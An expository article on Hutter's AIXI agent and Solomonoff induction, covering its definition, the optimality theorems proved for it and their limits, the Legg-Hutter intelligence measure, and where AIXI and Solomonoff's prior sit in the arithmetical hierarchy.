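# AIXI and universal Bayesian agents: what has been proved about their computability and optimality

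## The agent AIXI and how it is defined

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an agent that learns and acts in an unknown environment. The agent gives some probability to every environment that a computer program can describe, and more to those with short programs. It revises these probabilities as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can carry out that calculation exactly, so researchers mainly prove theorems about AIXI. Most of these theorems concern how far it is from being computable and in what sense, if any, its behaviour is optimal.

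AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that receive a numerical reward after each action and must learn by trial and error how to get more of it. Most work in the field assumes that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to know, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. Video games often fit these assumptions, since a player who loses can start again. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that drives off a cliff cannot recover. Hutter's framework makes neither assumption, which is why positive results are hard to obtain in it.

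### From prediction to action

AIXI grew out of a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The problem is to say how a sequence of symbols will continue when nobody knows what produces it. Solomonoff's answer starts from a universal Turing machine (UTM) $U$, a machine that can run every program. Feed it coin flips in place of a program, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with the string $x$:

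$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

$M(x)$ is the total weight of all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, where a program's weight is one half to the power of its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Shorter programs, which represent simpler explanations, count for more, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight. The predicted probability that the symbol $a$ follows $x$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

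A short argument shows why this works. Suppose the true source is a computable probability distribution $P$, and let $p$ be a program that makes $U$ imitate it. With probability $2^{-|p|}$ the coin flips begin with exactly this program, and from then on $U$ behaves like the source. So $M(x) \geq 2^{-|p|}P(x)$ for every $x$, or, after taking logarithms,

$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\leq\; -\log_2 P(x) + |p|.$$

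*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the bound in this form. The left side measures how badly $M$ has predicted the whole string $x$, and it exceeds the score of a predictor that knew the source by at most $|p|$ bits. Since $|p|$ stays fixed however long the string grows, the excess errors must dwindle. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of squared differences between his predictions and the true probabilities is finite for any computable source. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) restates this theorem. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (December 1999) adds bounds on the number of wrong guesses compared with those of a predictor that knows the source.

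If a program of length $|p|$ generates a deterministic sequence, Solomonoff's method makes at most about $1.4\,|p|$ errors in total, or roughly 139 for a 100-bit program. Leike cautions that although the errors are few, the probability that $M$ gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

A predictor's guesses, however, do not affect the sequence it is predicting. In his April 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter extended the idea to agents whose actions influence what they see next. Decision theory already covered the case in which the agent knows the true probabilities $\mu$ of its environment. The agent computes the expected reward of every course of action and takes the one with the highest. Hutter called this agent AI$\mu$. Because $\mu$ is usually unknown, he replaced it with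 a universal distribution of Solomonoff's kind, $\xi$. The resulting agent was AI$\xi$, later called AIXI. Hutter acknowledged in the same report that the model is uncomputable.

Hutter developed the theory at length in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the later work came from his students and collaborators, many of them at the Australian National University in Canberra. By the time of his retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Shane Legg had written a thesis on the intelligence measure associated with AIXI, and Joel Veness and colleagues had built computable approximations that learned simple games. Jan Leike's 2016 thesis, supervised by Hutter, supplied most of the negative results. Hutter, Quarel and Catt published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024. Research continues with *Embedded Universal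 Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper co-written by Hutter that starts from AIXI to describe agents that model themselves as part of the world.

### The agent and its environment

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Then the next step begins. For a robot, the actions are motor commands, the observations are camera images and other sensor data, and the reward might come from a human supervisor. The list of everything so far is the history,

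$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. In this theory, an agent is defined entirely by its policy.

An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept after every history and action. The expression $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the usual notation for the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The letter $\mu$ stands for the environment the agent is really in.

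Hutter's class of environments has a forbidding name: AIXI considers all *lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures*. "Chronological" rules out influence from the future, so that a percept may depend on earlier actions and never on later ones. "Conditional" means that the environment takes the actions as given and attaches no probabilities to them. (Leike prefers "contextual", because $\nu$ is not a conditional probability in the ordinary sense.) A "semimeasure" is a probability assignment whose total may fall below 1:

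$$\sum_{e_t} \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\leq\; \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}).$$

The missing probability is the probability that no further percept arrives because the program behind the environment has stopped producing output. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can produce better and better estimates of each probability from below, but may never give a bound on their error.

A Bayesian agent needs a list of hypotheses. An algorithm can list every environment of this kind, because each one corresponds to a Turing machine and all Turing machines can be listed. Some of the listed programs stop producing output at some point, and no general method can detect them all and remove them. The definition therefore allows semimeasures so that the list can be complete.

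The class is very large. It includes multi-armed bandits, in which each action plays a slot machine with fixed odds. It also includes worlds that the agent can only partly observe and worlds with traps, which are parts the agent cannot leave once it has entered them. Leike argues that the class plausibly includes the physical world, since the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable. The definition still idealizes the agent as separate from its environment, interacting with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but not for a robot, whose processor is part of its environment.

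### Discounting and value

The agent is meant to maximize its total reward, but over an infinite future this sum can be infinite, and then maximizing it is not meaningful. The standard remedy is a discount function, which gives each step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$ so that the weights have a finite sum. The total weight from step $t$ on is $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so each step's weight is $\gamma$ times the previous one.

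How far ahead does such an agent look? Strictly speaking, forever, but most of the weight lies near the present. The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of steps $k$ for which

$$\Gamma_{t+k} / \Gamma_t \;\leq\; \varepsilon,$$

that is, the number of steps after which no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight is left. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 44 steps, at every age of the agent. Other discount functions behave differently. If $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, the horizon for the same $\varepsilon$ is about $99t$, so that the agent at step 100 plans for nearly ten thousand steps and looks further ahead the older it gets. Several later theorems hold only for a horizon that stays bounded, or only for one that does not grow too quickly.

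The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right].$$

The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, given a history, is the expected sum of the discounted future rewards the agent receives by following $\pi$ in $\nu$ from then on, divided by the total discount weight that remains. This division keeps every value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means full reward at every future step, and a value of 0 means no reward. Ignoring rewards beyond the effective horizon changes a value by at most $\varepsilon$.

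The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy reaches from that history on. One can unfold it step by step. Write $V^*_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)$ for the best value still attainable once the agent has taken the action $a_t$. Then

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\bigl(\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V^*_\nu(h_{<t}a_te_t)\bigr).$$

To evaluate an action, the agent adds the reward each possible percept brings now to the best value attainable afterwards, then averages these sums, weighted by the percepts' probabilities. The best action has the highest average. The agent calculates later values in the same way, so planning alternates endlessly between choosing the best action and averaging over what may happen. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, assume that the sets of actions and percepts are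 finite and that rewards are bounded. Under these conditions, an optimal policy exists for every environment in the class.

### The universal prior, the mixture and AIXI

All of this presupposes an environment $\nu$ to plan in, and the agent does not know which one it faces. It therefore begins with a prior. A universal prior $w$ gives every environment in the class $\mathcal{M}$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, and the weights add up to at most 1. The usual choice is

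$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$ on the chosen UTM. The universal mixture is the average of all environments under these weights:

$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}).$$

The probability of some percepts given some actions is the average of the probabilities assigned by every environment in the class, weighted by the prior. As with Solomonoff's $M$, this mixture can also be defined using programs, by adding up $2^{-|p|}$ for every program $p$ that outputs those percepts when it reads those actions. Leike and Hutter note that the two versions are equivalent but don't always give equal numbers. If the prior is lower semicomputable, as the usual one is, the mixture belongs to the class it averages over, so the agent's overall belief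 is itself one of its hypotheses.

Learning needs no extra rule. After a history, the weight of each environment becomes

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w_\nu\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})},$$

so environments that gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the average gain weight, and the others lose it. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the single environments under these updated weights. AIXI is the policy that is optimal in the mixture:

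$$\pi^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \in \arg\max_{a}\; V^*_\xi(h_{<t}a).$$

After each history, take an action whose optimal value under $\xi$ is highest; if several actions tie, any of them will do.

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected value under AIXI's own prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that this guarantee concerns the average under the prior, and that AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment. Because the guarantee follows directly from AIXI's definition, its significance depends on the prior.

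The definition of AIXI does not specify a single agent until someone chooses a discount function, a rule for breaking ties and a universal Turing machine. The choice of machine determines which environments have short programs, and so which ones the agent initially gives the most weight. Hutter's 2000 report calls the theory parameterless, while *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as "nearly parameter-free".

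### Does the choice of machine matter?

For prediction there is a reassuring answer, the invariance theorem. Let $U$ and $U'$ be two universal machines. Since $U$ can run anything, it can run a translator for programs written for $U'$, and the other way round. A shortest program on one machine therefore becomes a program on the other at the cost of the translator's length:

$$|K_U(\nu) - K_{U'}(\nu)| \;\leq\; c_{U,U'} \quad\text{for every } \nu.$$

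The constant depends only on the pair of machines. The bound on Solomonoff's errors grows with the complexity of the source, so changing the machine also shifts the bound by a constant, however long the sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that, once both sets of weights are rescaled to add up to 1, changing the machine raises an environment's weight by a factor of at most $4^c$. One factor of $2^c$ comes from the program's length and the other from the rescaling.

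A constant can still be large. With a translator of only 10 bits, $4^c$ is already about a million. There is also no upper bound on $c$ over all machines, because one can build a universal machine on which every program is longer than $m$ bits. Leike and Hutter observe that nothing then guarantees fewer than $m$ errors. The errors still end, even for a predictor with a bad machine, because it keeps receiving data whether or not it guessed well.

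The theorem about program lengths and the limit on how far the weights can move still apply to an agent that acts, but the agent's data depend on its actions. In 2000 Hutter noted that $\xi$ assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, and he named this as one source of the difficulty in proving bounds for his agent. A case with two actions shows what can go wrong.

### A safe action and a risky one

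Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The risky action gives either always 1 (hypothesis A) or always 0 (hypothesis B), and trying it once reveals which. The agent assigns prior probability $w$ to A and $1 - w$ to B. It discounts geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the present step has a tenth of the total weight and all later steps together have nine tenths.

Playing safe forever has the value 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent tries the risky action first. If A is true, it receives 1 now and goes on receiving 1, for a value of 1. If B is true, it receives nothing now, returns to the safe action and ends up with $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Trying first is therefore worth

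$$w \times 1 + (1-w) \times 0.45,$$

which exceeds 0.5 only if $w$ is greater than $1/11$, or about 0.091. At $w = 0.2$ trying is worth 0.56, and the agent tries. At $w = 0.05$ it is worth 0.4775, and the agent plays safe.

Both hypotheses predicted that the safe action would give a reward of 0.5, so observing that reward leaves the probability of A at 0.05. The agent therefore faces the same comparison at every later step and always chooses the safe action. Planning to try the other action later does not help, because that only postpones a choice worth less than 0.5. If A is true, the agent receives 0.5 at every step forever, although a reward of 1 was available.

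Given its beliefs, the agent is right not to try the action. It assigns 95 percent probability to B, under which a try loses 0.05 in value, and 5 percent to A, under which a try gains 0.5. The expected loss of 0.0475 outweighs the expected gain of 0.025. The agent predicts its own future rewards perfectly, but it never learns the value of the action it does not take.

A Bayesian agent sometimes explores. At $w = 0.2$ it gives up a sure 0.5 for an action that will probably pay nothing, because what it learns could increase its later rewards. AIXI likewise explores whenever the expected benefit makes up for the reward it expects to give up, and it needs no separate instruction to do so. For a general $\gamma$ the threshold on $w$ is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which falls as the agent becomes more patient. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is just under 0.01, so the agent with $w = 0.05$ does try the action.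 But the threshold is above zero for every $\gamma$ below 1, so a small enough positive $w$ still keeps the agent from trying.

In AIXI, the two weights come from program lengths. The threshold of $1/11$ corresponds to odds of one to ten for A. If the shortest program for A is three bits longer than the one for B, the odds are one to eight and the agent tries the risky action. If it is four bits longer, the odds are one to sixteen and the agent never tries it. This one-bit difference determines whether the agent earns 1 forever or 0.5 forever, and any realistic translator between two machines would be far longer than one bit. With the same four-bit difference, a predictor that only watches the risky action's payoffs would guess wrong once and be right from then on. The invariance theorem therefore does not simply carry over from prediction to action, and according to Leike and Hutter, no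 such theorem is known for AIXI.

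## The optimality theorems proved first, and what remains of them

The first optimality theorems for AIXI hold for every universal Turing machine. In 2002 Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved most of them for any countable class of environments and any prior that gives each environment a positive weight. They rest on the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the single environments. If $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ from the first step on, then

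$$V^\pi_\xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu V^\pi_\nu.$$

AIXI maximizes the left side by definition, so it also maximizes the right side.

The optimal value in the mixture, $V^*_\xi$, can be less than the weighted average of the optimal values $V^*_\nu$, but never more, because a single policy has to be used in all the environments. Take the earlier choice between a safe action that gives reward 0.5 and a risky one that always gives 1 (hypothesis A) or always 0 (hypothesis B). With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a probability of 0.2 for A, trying the risky action first has value 0.56. An agent that will be told the right hypothesis before it starts can expect $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, which is 0.04 more.

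### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property. AIXI maximizes a weighted average of performance across the environments, and every weight is positive. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one would therefore have a higher average than AIXI, which is impossible.

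Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and in a small class of environments it does exclude some policies. Suppose that A and B are the only environments. A policy that always takes the risky action, even after getting no reward, has value 1 in A and 0 in B. A policy that tries the risky action but switches to the safe one after a bad result has values 1 and 0.45, so the first policy is not Pareto optimal. Always taking the safe action gives 0.5 in both environments. This policy and the switching policy are both Pareto optimal, because each has a higher value than the other in one environment.

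In the class that AIXI uses, the condition excludes nothing. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal there. Take any policy $\pi$ and suppose that a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Call this history $h$, and let $k$ be the step at which they part. Leike and Hutter construct an environment with the following rules:

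1. In the first $k-1$ steps, the agent receives the percepts recorded in $h$, whatever it does.
2. If the agent's action at step $k$ is the one that $\pi$ takes after $h$, the reward is 1 from then on, forever.
3. After any other action at step $k$, the reward is 0 forever.

Both policies collect the same rewards until they diverge at step $k$. From then on $\pi$ receives reward 1 at every step and the rival receives 0, so the value of $\pi$ is higher by $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 11$, the difference is about 0.35. The rival therefore does worse in at least one environment, which contradicts the assumption.

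This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so the theorem holds even for classes much smaller than AIXI's. Leike later extended the proof to stochastic policies, using an environment that rewards an action that $\pi$ takes with higher probability than the rival does.

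Hutter's theorem is still true, but it does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that repeats one action forever or one that tries to collect as little reward as possible.

### Balanced Pareto optimality

Hutter had already proposed a stricter condition in 2002. A large improvement in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few others, and Pareto optimality takes no account of such trades. A policy $\pi$ is *balanced Pareto optimal* if, for every rival $\tilde\pi$,

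$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu \bigl(V^\pi_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\bigr) \;\geq\; 0.$$

Another agent may do better than AIXI in some environments, but its weighted gains there never exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. This is because AIXI maximizes the weighted average of reward across environments.

Under this condition, a rival that does worse than AIXI in only one environment $\lambda$, by an amount $\Delta$, can do better in any other environment $\eta$ by at most $\Delta\, w_\lambda/w_\eta$. If the weights come from program lengths and the program for $\eta$ is ten bits shorter than the one for $\lambda$, this bound is about a thousandth of the loss. If the program for $\eta$ is ten bits longer, the bound is about a thousand times the loss.

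So the guarantee is weak in environments the agent gives little weight. An agent that assigns A a probability of 0.05 never tries the risky action. A rival that tries it first loses 0.05 under B and gains 0.5 under A, ten times its loss. The bound allows the rival to gain up to $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$ under A, so the cautious agent is still balanced Pareto optimal.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The weighted average also serves as a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what the informal definitions of psychologists and other experts have in common, and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

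$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^\pi_\nu.$$

An agent's intelligence is the sum of its values in all the environments, with each value weighted by the environment's simplicity. In the 2007 version, the environments are computable and the value is the expected undiscounted sum of rewards. Legg and Hutter avoided discounting because a fixed discount rate sets a fixed horizon, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. To keep the sums finite, they admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Leike and Hutter instead use discounted values and AIXI's full class of environments. That class contains an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0, so every policy's score lies strictly between 0 and 1.

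Legg and Hutter argue that the measure puts simple agents in a sensible order. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and acts at random a tenth of the time, scores higher. These arguments are informal, and nobody can calculate the scores exactly because $K$ is incomputable.

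The measure is meant to reward good bets, which do not always succeed. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player receives ten dollars for every "yes". In the thirteenth round, without warning, a "yes" gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "no" and survive, but Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

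In the discounted version, a policy's intelligence is its value in the universal mixture, $\Upsilon(\pi) = V^\pi_\xi$. The sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality is then the difference between two intelligence scores, so a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest possible intelligence, as Leike states. AIXI has the highest score, but this is not independent evidence in its favour, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

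The discounted score is calculated from the first step only, so it depends little on what an agent does much later. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can come close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps in a table and repeating a single action after that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a table for 44 steps comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Their proof guarantees that such a table exists but gives no way to fill it in.

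The weights can also be disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The theorem would still hold with other positive weights, though for a different agent. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can alter the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but Leike and Hutter later constructed machines on which AIXI scores close to zero.

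### The self-optimizing theorem

An agent can do well on average across a class of environments and still do badly in the one it is actually in. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem addresses this problem. He calls a policy self-optimizing in a class if, as the agent's lifetime grows, its average reward per step approaches the best attainable average in every environment of the class. He proved that if any such policy exists, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over the class is also self-optimizing.

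For the proof, let $V$ stand for the average reward per step over a lifetime of $m$ steps, and let $\tilde\pi$ be a self-optimizing policy. Then for the true environment $\mu$,

$$w_\mu\bigl(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\bigr) \;\leq\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu\bigr) \;\leq\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\bigr).$$

The first inequality holds because the left side, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in $\mu$ times the weight of $\mu$, is one term of the sum in the middle, and no term of that sum is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted shortfall of all policies. As the lifetime grows, the shortfalls of $\tilde\pi$ go to zero in every environment, and so does their weighted average. Dividing by $w_\mu$ then shows that the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in $\mu$ also goes to zero. The division can make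 the bound much looser, since $1/w_\mu$ is about a million for an environment with a 20-bit program.

This version of the theorem compares agents built for longer and longer lifetimes. Hutter also proved a version with discounting, which follows a single agent as it grows older. That proof replaces the prior weight of $\mu$ with its updated weight $w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$, and it would fail if the updated weight shrank to zero. Hutter rules this out using the ratio of the probabilities that $\xi$ and $\mu$ assign to the percepts so far. If $\mu$ is the true environment, the expected next value of this ratio is never higher than its present value. The ratio therefore converges to a finite number with probability 1, which keeps the weight of $\mu$ away from zero.

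The discounted version requires the comparison policies to be close to optimal from the histories that actually occur, a condition that, according to Leike, has caused much confusion. If another policy explores thoroughly before a Bayesian agent takes over, the theorem can guarantee that the Bayesian agent will do well from there. It guarantees nothing about histories that the Bayesian agent produces itself, unless the condition holds for those too.

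No policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments. Consider two environments in which only the first action matters. In one, going left brings a reward of 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected average reward of $p$ in the first and $1-p$ in the second, however long its lifetime, while the best attainable average is 1 in both.

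This pair does not settle the discounted version, which measures the shortfall from the present history on, because once the agent has made the wrong choice, every policy earns nothing and the shortfall is zero. The difficulty for the discounted version comes from environments that change after the agent has stopped exploring. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. The condition must therefore fail on AIXI's own histories as well, since otherwise AIXI would be asymptotically optimal by the theorem.

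In 2007 Legg and Hutter summarized the theorem more generously, writing that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so, including bandits and prediction problems. But the sums in the proof run over the agent's whole class of environments. Even when AIXI faces a bandit, its mixture still contains all the environments with traps, so the right-hand sum need not go to zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that, without further assumptions about the universal machine, one cannot claim that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem.

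### Environments in which no mistake is final

The theorem does apply to Bayesian agents with a narrower prior. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest observation, called the state, and the current action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so the agent can always return to an earlier state.

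Hutter showed that self-optimizing policies exist for this class by describing one. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For the rest of its life it follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The random phase takes up a fraction $m^{-1/3}$ of the lifetime, and the errors in the estimates are of the same order. An agent with a lifetime of a million steps would explore for 10,000 steps and have estimation errors on the order of one percent, times a constant that depends on the environment.

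By the theorem, a Bayesian agent whose prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes is then also self-optimizing, without a separate exploration phase. The prior must be over a countable set, such as all those processes with rational transition probabilities. Bandits are ergodic Markov decision processes, and Hutter believed the discounted result was new even for them.

With discounting, the horizon has to grow without limit. Hutter's condition is that $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ approaches 1, so a reward one step later eventually counts almost as much as a reward now. The discount $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ meets this condition, but geometric discounting does not.

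The safe and the risky action show what difference it makes. Suppose the agent considers whether to try the risky action at step $t$ or one step later. If A is true, waiting loses 0.5 at step $t$. If B is true, the trial costs 0.5 either way, but the later loss has a smaller discount weight. Trying now is better than waiting one step if

$$\frac{w}{1-w} \;>\; 1 - \frac{\gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t},$$

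where $w$ is the probability of A. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, the right side is always 0.1. An agent with $w = 0.05$ has odds of 1 to 19, which is too low, and it never tries. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ the right side shrinks as the agent ages. It first falls below 1/19 at step 37, so the same agent plays safe for 36 steps and then tries the risky action. A smaller $w$ only postpones the trial.

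With a bounded horizon, as Leike notes, a sufficiently unfavourable prior can keep a Bayesian agent from becoming optimal even in this forgiving class.

### What the agent learns about its own policy

One guarantee does carry over to AIXI itself, in every environment of its class and for every universal prior. Let an agent follow any policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$. Then, with probability 1,

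$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The agent's estimate of how much reward its policy will bring converges to the correct value, a result called on-policy convergence. Hutter's 2005 book has a weaker form, in which the error vanishes only on average over the possible histories. Leike proved the form given here.

The mixture $\xi$ gives every sequence of percepts at least $w_\mu$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. As the history grows, the forecasts made with $\xi$ and with $\mu$ therefore converge on the entire future under $\pi$. The values converge too, because each is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so they can differ by no more than the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event.

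This result concerns the accuracy of forecasts, and an agent may accurately forecast a poor outcome. For example, the agent that always plays safe has a correct forecast for the safe action from the first step, even if the risky action would give twice the reward. No theorem guarantees that AIXI's estimates for actions it does not take will ever become correct.

The optimality proofs all start from the fact that the agent maximizes an average under its own weights. They apply equally to an agent with $w = 0.2$, which tries the risky action at once, and to the one with $w = 0.05$, which never does. Each is Bayes-optimal and has the highest possible intelligence score under its own weights. Which agent earns more depends on whether A is true, which cannot be proved from the definition.

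## How far AIXI is from being computable

The optimality theorems assume that AIXI has finished its calculations, but no computer can finish them. A program can still get closer and closer to the answer for some incomputable problems, though not for all. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies AIXI's difficulty using the arithmetical hierarchy, a ranking of such problems from mathematical logic.

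### The arithmetical hierarchy

The best-known incomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but if it never halts, we can't find that out just by waiting.

Formally, program $n$ halts if there is a number $k$ such that $n$ has stopped after $k$ steps. For any given $k$, a computer can check whether $n$ has stopped by then. Problems that consist of one "there is" followed by a checkable condition form the level $\Sigma_1$. Their negations form $\Pi_1$. For example, "program $n$ never halts" is in $\Pi_1$ because it means that for all $k$, $n$ is still running after $k$ steps. Problems in both levels form $\Delta_1$, and these are exactly the problems a computer can decide. It does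 so by searching for a confirmation and a refutation in parallel, since one of the searches must succeed.

More quantifiers make harder problems. Does program $n$ print infinitely many symbols? It does if for all $m$ there is a $k$ such that $n$ has printed at least $m$ symbols after $k$ steps. This question has the form "for all, there is", which puts it in $\Pi_2$. In general, a set $A$ of numbers is in $\Sigma_n$ if

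$$x \in A \iff \exists k_1\, \forall k_2\, \exists k_3 \ldots\; \eta(x, k_1, \ldots, k_n),$$

with $n$ alternating quantifiers and a condition $\eta$ that a computer can check. $\Pi_n$ contains the complements of these sets, and $\Delta_n$ contains the sets that are in both $\Sigma_n$ and $\Pi_n$. Everything in $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ is also in $\Delta_2$, everything in $\Delta_2$ is also in $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$, and so on upward.

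We can also describe the levels by the oracles they require. A halting oracle is a device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. A computer with this oracle can decide every problem in $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$, but Turing's argument shows that it cannot solve the halting problem for computers with the same oracle. By Post's theorem, a set is in $\Sigma_2$ exactly when a machine with a halting oracle can confirm membership in it. For $\Sigma_3$, the machine needs an oracle for $\Sigma_2$ problems, and each further level needs a stronger oracle.

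Without an oracle, a program can reach no higher than $\Delta_2$, and it reaches that level only in the limit. For the halting problem, again, a program can start with the guess "never halts", run $n$, and change its guess if $n$ stops. It changes its guess at most once, and its last guess is always right. But while the guess is "never halts", the run doesn't show whether that guess is the last. A problem is limit computable if some program's guesses settle on the right answer in this way, and the limit-computable problems are exactly those in $\Delta_2$. A number is limit computable if some program's estimates converge to its true value. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped.

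Logicians show that a problem needs a certain level by proving that it is hard for that level. A problem is $\Sigma_1$-hard if a program can translate every $\Sigma_1$ problem into it. Any method for solving it would then also solve the halting problem, which is itself $\Sigma_1$.

### Solomonoff's prior

AIXI's mixture $\xi$ is built like Solomonoff's prior $M$. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) determined where $M$ falls in the arithmetical hierarchy. One can estimate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever the output of a program $p$ is found to begin with $x$. The estimate never decreases, so this procedure eventually confirms that $M(x)$ exceeds a given number if it does, but may never rule this out if it doesn't. $M$ is therefore in $\Sigma_1$.

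$M$ is not in $\Delta_1$. If it were computable, a short program could generate a sequence $z$ of zeros and ones by the rule

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M(1 \mid z_{<t}) > \tfrac12, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At each step the program for $z$ prints a symbol to which $M$ gives a probability of at most one half, so the first $t$ symbols together have a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But $M$ gives a probability of at least $2^{-|p|}$ to anything that a program $p$ of length $|p|$ prints. The two bounds contradict each other once $t$ exceeds the length of the program for $z$. If that program is 100 bits long, this happens at the 101st symbol.

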